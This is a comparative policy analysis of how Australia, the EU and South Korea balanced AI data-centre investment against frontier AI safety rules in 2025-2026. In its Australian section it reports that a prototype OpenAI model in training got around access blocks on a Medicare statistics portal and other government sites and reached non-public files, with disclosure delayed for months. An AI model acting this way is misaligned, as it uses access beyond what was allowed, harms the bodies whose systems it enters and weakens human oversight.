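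Albanese also refused to give developers a copyright exception. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist had control, including over the price, and that anything less was theft. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* confirmed that the government was still ruling out an exception. How licensing would work remained unresolved, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

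The refusal frustrated OpenAI and Anthropic, yet in September both still had partners seeking approval for their data centres. This is fairly good evidence that the copyright rule didn't outweigh the appeal of the sites. The rule may still affect how the companies use them. A developer can train its models abroad, as developers already do with Australian works, and use the Sydney building only to run them.

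None of these imposes a duty to prevent serious harm from a model. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that month that frontier risks, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, were different in kind from everyday harms, according to Maddocks. But when ministers set out their safety priorities a week after Albanese's speech, they concentrated on everyday harms. *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026) lists a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated government decisions, but not independent testing of frontier models.

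Albanese's speech also contained the clearest public sign that fear of losing investment limited what he would propose. He said the government would not try to legislate for every risk: "That only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether." He didn't say which rules he had left out for this reason.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model that was still in training was researching public spending on medicines. It got around blocks on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), which bases this account on government statements, reports that the model obtained no personal details. The files contained aggregated data that the government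 has since published.

OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. It told the government in September by emailing a general address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's agents had breached at least four Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal. The premier of New South Wales then said that an agent had also got into a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

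Albanese later described the direct consequences of the breach as minor. The political consequences were much larger, partly because the breach involved Medicare, which he had praised at the start of his July speech as one of the truest expressions of Australian society. The delay also mattered, because the government had been unaware of the breach for almost three months.

The breach also undermined the official reason for shelving the guardrails, that existing law was strong enough. The government learned of the incident only because OpenAI told it. Several experts wanted the company prosecuted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the criminal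 law had to catch up with what AI systems can now do.

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the disclosure, with members from both main parties. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It called for independent experts to be placed inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, and for security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

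That second recommendation applies conditionality to model safety, which Britain's Data Centre Covenant doesn't do. The recommendation's weakness is that a developer could avoid the conditions by training its models abroad.

### What the government announced on 10 November

The package Albanese announced four weeks later avoids this weakness. Its standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). They are mainly market-access rules, so a company couldn't escape them by moving the Sydney data centre.

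EconoTimes lists six duties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations of their models, report incidents quickly and publish safety and security frameworks. They would also have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, and comply with updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

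The reference to development matters because the model that entered the Medicare portal was still in training, so a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to it.

The six do not include an order to withdraw a model or stop running it, so companies that already publish frameworks and let outsiders test their models might find the package fairly easy to comply with.

None of this was law when Albanese announced it. The government had not published a bill or an estimate of compliance costs, and it promised further consultation before giving more details.

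| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | Announced, with no date for a bill |
| Regulator and penalties | Announced, with no penalty amounts |
| Criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | The government agreed to consider it |
| Power and water standards for data centres | Announced in July, with a bill planned for early 2027 |
| Artists' control over training on their work | Developers already need licences; the government has promised clearer law |

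The criminal offence comes from the rapid review. It would apply when a company's model did something harmful and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Several of these are only recommendations to consider a measure, including mandatory incident reporting. Albanese went further in his announcement by committing to legislate for mandatory reporting.

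### How companies and Washington responded

OpenAI apologised for the breach and added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in ways it shouldn't. In October, a month before the full package, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Reporting is also one of the less demanding duties, and OpenAI could hardly have opposed it just after telling a government about a hack three months late. Kwon's support doesn't show that OpenAI accepts independent evaluations backed by penalties.

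OpenAI and NextDC had said they would comply with the planned data centre restrictions. Anthropic declined to comment on the Queensland project when Reuters asked in September.

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news had already angered the Trump administration, which also called a plan to make platforms responsible for user safety "censorship". Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the United Nations, said in September that it was unclear how the United States would respond to tougher AI rules. Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, doubted that Australian ministers expected a backlash. He thought that if they did, they had decided voters' concern about AI mattered more.

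At the start of December, the new duties had been announced less than four weeks earlier, too recently to judge their effect on investment. OpenAI was still involved in the Sydney project on the day of the announcement. A company has little reason to cancel a project over a bill that nobody has drafted, particularly when it can still influence its contents.

### Did the pledges ever have much hold?

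The pledges may never have had much influence over the government. The best evidence for this is that Albanese announced expensive energy duties and refused the copyright exception in July, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach.

In July, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* already described a significant change of policy. The companies that had to bear these costs were also planning the largest data centres, and because their projects had no permits, they could still have withdrawn at little cost. A government afraid of losing them would probably have started somewhere else.

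The other reading is that the pledges did hold back safety rules until a public shock overcame their influence. In July the government was willing to regulate power, water and copyright, but it announced the duties for frontier developers only after the breach. Albanese had also warned that too much legislation could cost Australia investment.

The July rules are an imperfect test of the first reading because they directly benefit households, musicians and journalists, which a testing duty does not. Before September, a minister could leave out independent testing with little political risk, even if the pledges had only a slight influence, because the breach had not yet given voters a reason to care about it.

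A security breach can also change policy without reducing any investor's influence. Australian ministers had said that existing law was sufficient, but the September breach was strong evidence that it wasn't, and they may simply have changed their minds. Such evidence doesn't persuade every government, since Britain refused to pass a national law after similar attacks.

Investment may have strengthened the case for safety rules. Charlton told Middleton that Australia would get the benefits of AI only if it could guarantee safety and public confidence. Public confidence has a practical effect because data centres need planning approval and face growing local opposition. After the breach, Abigail Boyd, a Greens politician who chairs a New South Wales inquiry into data centres, said the state should consider the social harms of AI when it decides on planning applications. If residents can block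 a data centre, a government that wants it built has a reason to regulate the company behind it. The parliamentary committee's final report in November similarly backed data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do the training, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

On this evidence, the pledges had little influence on energy and copyright rules. They may have had some influence on frontier safety rules before September, but the evidence for that is mostly one sentence in Albanese's speech and Middleton's account of arguments within his party. If the advice given to ministers in late 2025 is ever released, it could show whether anyone connected the guardrails with the Sydney project.

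The bill will be a harder test than the announcement. Albanese has promised to consult both industry and Australia's trading partners on the standards, which gives the companies and Washington a chance to object to particular duties while public anger fades. If the draft drops the independent evaluations but keeps the reporting duty that OpenAI supports, the second interpretation will look much stronger. Australia will also have given up the early leverage that Albanese said it had to use if New South Wales and Queensland approve the two projects before Parliament votes.

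## The European Union: investment drives and the delay of parts of the AI Act

At the end of 2026 the European Union already had binding duties on frontier developers, while Britain and Australia were still deciding whether to impose them. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

On paper, the Union is the hardest government for a company to pressure. A developer that withdraws gives up a market of about 450 million people. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the AI Act also covers companies based elsewhere if they sell AI in the Union or if people there use what their systems produce. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by moving a data centre to Texas.

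The EU's bargaining position is also stronger because its law already exists. A company that disliked Britain's planned testing bill only needed ministers to do nothing. To remove a duty from EU law, a company has to persuade the European Commission to propose a change and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, to approve it.

The AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It also sets duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan and AI used as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. Many of the companies with these duties are manufacturers, banks and recruiters rather than AI laboratories. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, the strictest of which cover the most capable models. Only these strictest duties are close to the frontier safety rules that Britain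 shelved and Australia announced.

### The Paris pledges

In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris and announced €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly in data centres. The largest share came from MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. It plans to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris (Lahaye, 2026, *Follow the money*). Its partners are Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, pledged €20 billion by 2030, mainly through its data centre company Data4. The cloud company Fluidstack offered another €10 billion.

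MGX and Brookfield together account for between 46% and 64% of the total. Both are financial investors that pay for buildings and chips and earn their return from the companies that use them. The AI Act's duties on models fall on those companies, so the biggest investors had only an indirect reason to care about the duties.

At the same summit Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Private investors said they had set aside about €150 billion of this for AI in Europe. The rest was public money, so the Union was making promises to investors as well as receiving them. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

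Speakers at the summit also called for lighter rules. The American vice president's attack on European regulation got the most attention, but Macron promised to simplify the rules, and EU officials spoke of cutting bureaucratic barriers. Soon afterwards the Commission withdrew a proposed liability directive that would have made it easier to sue companies over harm caused by AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the withdrawal to criticism from industry leaders and politicians, some of whom had argued that such rules would discourage investment.

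The speeches in Paris are very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, although the timing makes it look like a concession to investors. The Commission announced it in its annual work programme, which takes weeks to prepare. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022, governments had made little progress on it, and the official reason for the withdrawal was that no agreement was in sight. The summit's organisers and the Commission may have been responding to the same change in political mood.

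### How much of the French total is firm

Ten months after the summit, the French government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, or about 83%, according to an estimate by the newspaper La Tribune that Lahaye cites. But *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a January press release from the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, reports that data centre developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of power in France, of which only 5.8 gigawatts, or 20%, had both a site and commitments for a grid connection.

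The figures differ partly because the 28.6 gigawatts seems to include projects unrelated to the summit. "Secured" may also mean only that investors had found somewhere to build. Thirteen companies or groups had announced projects at the summit or at France's investment conferences, and the ministry reported that more than 75% of them had secured a site or were in the process of doing so, which is close to La Tribune's 83%. Neither figure measures signed construction contracts or money spent.

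The amount in operation must be much smaller. The French state has put five sites on a fast track, where developers can expect more than 700 megawatts of grid capacity within three to four years. The largest data centre opened in France by 2025 has a capacity of 120 megawatts, while the one at Fouju is meant to reach 1,400.

ActuIA reported that Fouju was under construction by June 2026. By November it faced six legal challenges from environmental groups, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in Le Monde. In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, data centre operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build. Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center*, adds that phantom projects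 can clog the queue there, as they do in Britain.

InvestAI is further behind. Nearly two years after announcing it, the Union has not chosen anyone to build a gigafactory. The Commission received 77 proposals, with an indicative value of more than €230 billion, when it asked informally who might want to build one. The formal call, which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money, with at least €20 billion expected from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). It closed on 12 November, and the winners will not be known until early 2027.

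### The campaign against the Act

The best-known threat to leave the Union came before the Act became law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the Union if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant losing all of OpenAI's European customers. The quick retraction suggests that he was bluffing or had spoken loosely.

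European companies ran a more effective campaign. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. Start-up founders and investors had made a similar appeal a few days earlier. The companies wanted the pause to cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness.

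Investors had offered the €150 billion for InvestAI through the EU AI Champions Initiative, the same group that was behind the large companies' letter. This is the closest link between a pledge and a request for weaker rules in the European case. But the letter contained no threat to withdraw the money, and the Commission rejected the request within days. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

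Meta publicly refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta is still bound by the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission had warned that they could expect more scrutiny, Euronews (2025) reported.

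Meta had already gone a little further in 2024, when it withheld some new models from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint then was mainly about privacy law. A threat to withhold one product is more believable than a threat to leave the EU altogether.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act after all. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union approved the resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in June 2026.

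| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
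| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products, but some of its effects will last longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Each extra month therefore adds more exempt systems. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but now may not have to for years.

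The Omnibus also softened some duties permanently. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

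Some changes did not favour the industry. Besides adding the new ban, the Omnibus gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, including cases where one company built the model and a sister company built the system.

### The rules for the most capable models

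Developers of the most capable models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce any risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code of practice asks its signatories to write a safety framework. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also order the company to take a model off the market, a power that Australia's six announced duties don't include.

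The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked those with the most capable models additional questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

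These are early steps, and the regulator is small. Stan (2026) found in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the Union learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and, where necessary, to use evaluations, impose fines and remove products from the market. They also warned that the toughest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

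The research on labour standards suggested that governments competing for investment may keep their laws but neglect enforcement, so the staffing deserves attention. But there are more ordinary explanations. Any regulator struggles to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more, and four months is a short time to investigate and fine a large developer.

Investors did not visibly pull back as enforcement approached. In June 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI, promised €45 billion for three French data centres by 2031, and perhaps €75 billion in the longer run. Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion. These are still only pledges, but they are consistent with the theory, since OpenAI's duties in Europe are the same wherever SoftBank builds. The rules are more likely to delay or prevent product launches than to deter investment in data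 centres. Late or missing products were somewhat more common in the Union than in Britain.

### Why did the Union delay the high-risk duties?

The idea that the Paris pledges caused the delay fits the timing much better than it fits the contents of the Omnibus. The Commission proposed the delay nine months after the summit. But a fund that builds a data centre at Fouju gains almost nothing when a bank gets 16 more months to check its credit-scoring software. If the Commission had wanted to please the companies that fill data centres with chips, it would have delayed the duties on general-purpose models, which it did not do.

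The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate and secure, into specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union also blamed the slow creation of national authorities. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

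The missing standards explain the delay itself quite well. The Commission first proposed that the duties start a few months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. If the Commission had been using standards as a pretext, it would have had little reason to propose a start date that depended on them, although it could have hoped that they would stay late. But missing standards can't explain why the Omnibus permanently softened the duty to train staff.

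Pressure from European industry explains more of those details. The manufacturers and banks that signed the July letter face high-risk duties themselves, and machinery makers won their own exemption. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Still, the signatories asked for a two-year delay and a pause on the model rules, and got a delay of 12 to 16 months and no pause.

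The wider campaign for competitiveness began before the Paris summit. In a September 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of heavy regulation. A year later he called for a pause on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Since February 2025 the Commission has also proposed about a dozen omnibus laws covering defence, energy, chemicals and farming (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Data centre pledges can't explain a bill on farming, so the Commission would probably have sought cuts to the AI Act whatever happened at the summit.

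American trade pressure may also have contributed, and Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the Union's retreat. This explanation has the same weakness as the pledge explanation. Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, so Washington had more reason to object to the duties on those models than to the parts of the Act that were delayed.

Late standards therefore probably explain most of the timing, and pressure from European industry and the competitiveness campaign explains why the Omnibus changed more than the timing. Specific pledges explain little, but the broader prospect of investment did matter, because the case for competitiveness is that companies will invest and grow more if rules cost them less. This fits Lindblom's account of business power, although the businesses were largely European companies already operating there,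 and most were not offering data centres.

### Sound policy or retreat?

The case for the delay is that a company can't reliably comply with a duty when nobody has agreed what counts as compliance. Without standards, a maker of hiring software might have spent heavily on one method of testing for bias, only for the eventual standard to require another. Small firms would have suffered most because they have fewer lawyers to manage the uncertainty.

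Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did not fix this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained time. Businesses that Politico interviewed found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow and complicated, while digital rights groups objected that it went too far.

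Chatham House takes the opposite view from Raposo. It describes the Union as retreating from safety towards competitiveness, in a world where "the gravitational pull of investment is stronger than that of comprehensive policy". This view has some merit. People denied a job or a loan by AI will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The delay also rewarded national governments for being late, since they missed their own deadlines and then voted for more time. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, so they have some influence over how long the drafting takes.

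A short delay to the high-risk duties was reasonable, but the exemption for systems already on sale is hard to defend on the same grounds. Once standards exist, companies could be given a later date to bring old products into line with them. Chatham House's description doesn't fit the frontier rules, which came into force on time and now have a regulator with real powers. The description will fit much better if the Commission never uses those powers.

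### What member states can still offer

The 27 member states compete hard for data centres under this shared law. The gigafactory proposals covered 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. France has cut the electricity tax for data centres since 2018 and lowered it again in its 2026 budget. It has identified 63 sites ready for development and offers some large projects a faster grid connection. In April 2026 the French parliament classed data centres as projects of major national interest, which lets developers bypass environmental and planning rules, according to Lahaye. SoftBank's first three sites include Dunkirk and Le Bosquel, where the state had promised fast grid connections.

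All of these inducements concern rules that depend on where a project is built, so an investor can credibly threaten to build in Spain or Germany instead. France can't offer a developer an exemption from model testing, because only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. For the same reason, France couldn't guarantee SoftBank that regulators would be lenient with OpenAI.

Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads the case, so a state that hosts many technology companies has a reason to enforce the law leniently. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by supervising them centrally, and the Omnibus extended this supervision to many of the systems that developers build on top of them.

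National authorities still enforce most of the high-risk duties and many of the bans. The researcher Bogucki told Euronews that member states may have "very different political appetites for enforcement", which could make enforcement as uneven as it has been under the GDPR. A government could understaff its authority to please a local employer, and this would be hard to prove.

A government that wants to give a favoured company more than this has to change the law for everyone. France tried to do so in 2023, partly to help Mistral, and with German and Italian support it won some concessions on the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral is now a partner in the Fouju campus alongside Bpifrance, so the French state has invested in a project whose success depends partly on a company that the Act regulates. France can defend that interest through its vote in the Council, but it needs enough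 other governments to agree, and many of them want to host the next campus.

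## South Korea: a binding AI law and foreign data-centre investment

South Korea passed a binding AI law in December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act came into force. The country has about 52 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million, so a company that left would lose a much smaller market. It also competes for data centres with neighbours that chose lighter rules. Japan regulates AI less strictly, and Singapore relies on official frameworks instead of a single law, as 김 (2026) reports in *같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*.

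The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one law, usually called the AI Basic Act in English, and passed it with support from both main parties. The vote took place in the same month that President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and was impeached (Choi, 2025, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

### What the law requires

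The duties closest to a frontier safety rule apply to very large models. A developer must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by a Seoul law firm, lists three conditions for a model to be covered. The model must have been trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations), use cutting-edge technology, and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's fundamental rights.

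The EU's computing threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of Korea's. The Ministry of Science and ICT cited American and Californian thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> as precedents in its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect, officials believed no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions for its frontier safety rule to apply. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was above the computing threshold, so the officials were presumably relying on the other two conditions.

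The law also regulates "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. It lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies must check whether their system is high-impact before they offer it. If it is, they need a risk-management plan, a way to explain the system's results, protection for users and a person to supervise it.

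Officials told Jie that only fully automated systems count and that no Korean service qualified yet, though some self-driving cars might later. But the law's definition doesn't mention full automation, so a later government could perhaps apply these duties much more widely without amending the law.

The duties most companies notice are about transparency. Companies must tell users when a service is based on generative AI and label its output, with clearer labels for realistic fake images, video and audio.

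Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they have total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) or at least a million Korean users a day. Ministry officials expected this to cover OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The requirement gives the ministry someone it can hold to Korean law, wherever the company keeps its servers.

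The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company that breaks the high-impact rules is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, but a company that refuses faces only the same fine. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, the EU's top fine of 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

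### How the ministry softened the law

The Assembly wrote the low fine into the law itself. The ministry made several further choices in the implementing decree, which it published in draft in September 2025. In the opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025) points to the high computing threshold and the decision not to add to the list of high-impact uses. The draft also exempted companies that only use someone else's AI from separate duties if the developer had already met its own.

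The ministry's largest concession was a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Min quotes official documents that compare its effect to "a regulatory moratorium". Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls that December to suspend the duties themselves, but promised flexible enforcement. Companies have therefore had legal duties since January 2026, but the ministry has generally not investigated or fined anyone who neglects them. It made an exception for serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

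Officials mainly argued that companies needed time to prepare and that the ministry wanted to promote the Korean AI industry more than regulate it. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's position among the world's top three AI powers. These reasons are believable because the grace period came with a help desk, consultants and money for certification costs, which a small Korean company needs far more than Amazon does. Officials hardly mentioned foreign data centres, but ministers could still have had them in mind, since attracting data centres was part of the same growth policy.

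The threshold is harder to explain as a favour to Korean companies. Their models are much smaller than the leading American ones, so a threshold at the EU's level would probably have covered mostly foreign developers. Those developers were the first to benefit from Korea's higher threshold, although it also lets Korean developers train larger models before reaching it.

During 2026 the Assembly changed the law mainly to promote AI. Amendments that took effect in July encouraged public bodies to consider AI products first, and another, passed in October, made government-funded projects share their training data. Some members wanted stricter safety rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine bills that members introduced in about six weeks that summer. One, from the opposition politician Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that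 could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit what their AI agents may do, while others would relax the labelling rules.

A study group advising the ministry leaned towards the status quo. After eight months of work, it had drafted proposals to tidy up the law's terminology and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, the newspaper ETNews reported on 9 December.

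### Which came first

| Date | AI rules | Investment announcements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans $5.88 billion of investment by 2027 |
| December 2024 | The Assembly passes the AI Basic Act, including the low fines | |
| June 2025 | | SK Group and AWS announce a 7 trillion won data centre in Ulsan |
| August 2025 | | Construction starts in Ulsan |
| September 2025 | The ministry publishes the draft decree and promises a grace period | BlackRock signs a memorandum with the ministry on data centres and energy |
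| October 2025 | | OpenAI signs letters of intent with Samsung and SK; Nvidia agrees to supply more than 260,000 chips |
| January 2026 | The law takes effect | |
| July 2026 | Amendments to promote AI take effect | SK Telecom plans up to 15 gigawatts of data centres |
| November 2026 | | Samsung SDS starts building in Gumi |

The Assembly had fixed the maximum fine before SK and AWS announced the Ulsan project, and the ministry had published the threshold and grace period before the BlackRock, OpenAI and Nvidia announcements. The announcements therefore cannot have weakened the provisions that preceded them. However, BlackRock, OpenAI and Nvidia may have been in talks with the government earlier, and the ministry could have chosen a softer decree with them in mind. The Ulsan announcement did come before the decree, by less than three months.

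These announcements also differed greatly in how firm they were. BlackRock's memorandum and OpenAI's letters of intent did not commit anyone to building anything. Nvidia's announcement was mostly a sale, since the government and Korean companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver were to buy the chips.

The Ulsan data centre is the firmest of the foreign-backed projects. SK is leading construction, and AWS is setting up its AI cloud service there. About 40 megawatts should open by November 2027 and the full 103 megawatts by February 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build 100 MW Data Center in Ulsan*. SK Group says the companies' 15-year partnership could eventually create up to 78,000 direct and indirect jobs. That forecast looks very high for a data centre of this size, though it includes later expansion.

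Work in Ulsan began on 29 August 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan*, 2025). The AI law had already passed, but the ministry didn't release its draft decree, which set out the detailed rules, until ten days later. AWS may have known roughly what to expect, but it evidently didn't consider the law a reason to wait.

The 2026 announcements are weaker evidence about foreign investors because they come from Korean companies with strong reasons to build at home. SK Telecom (2026) wants to build up to 15 gigawatts, about 145 times the capacity under construction in Ulsan, with the first 5 gigawatts opening in stages from 2029. Most of the 15 gigawatts is still only a plan. Samsung SDS has started work on 60 megawatts at a former Samsung factory.

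### What companies objected to

Early American criticism came from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praised the law's support for industry but called its definitions too broad and its labelling and computing thresholds blunt. It also opposed the rule on local representatives and argued that regulators should judge how AI systems perform instead of demanding paperwork. The complaint about thresholds has some merit, because a model can be dangerous without an enormous training run. But dropping the threshold would bring more developers under the law unless another test replaced it.

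The US Commerce Department's advice to exporters was calmer. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* told American companies to deal with the law before entering the market, and said Korea "remains attractive" because it combines regulation with support for industry and a transition period. (American trade negotiators have pushed harder against Korea's rules for online platforms.)

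AWS, the foreign company with the most at stake in Ulsan, praised the way Korea had introduced the law. In October 2026 Frederico Costa, its head of AI policy for Asia and the Pacific, said that Korea was right to start with a year of guidance, and that he often mentions the country to governments writing their own rules. He complained that differences between countries' rules force companies to rebuild the same service for each market. He also cited a survey in which European businesses that were unsure of their legal duties planned to invest about 20% less in AI than others. If that finding applies in Korea, a long grace period could itself reduce investment, because companies still don't know how strictly the ministry will apply the law.

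Korean businesses have complained more about the duties themselves. 조 (2026) found in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January 2027. It argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remained unsettled, and small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready, according to ETNews.

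These complaints suggest a source of pressure other than investment pledges. Labelling every image is already a nuisance for a start-up, while a foreign developer whose model falls outside the safety duties has little to object to. If the ministry extends the grace period, the needs of small Korean companies will be an obvious explanation, but the extension will also benefit OpenAI and Google.

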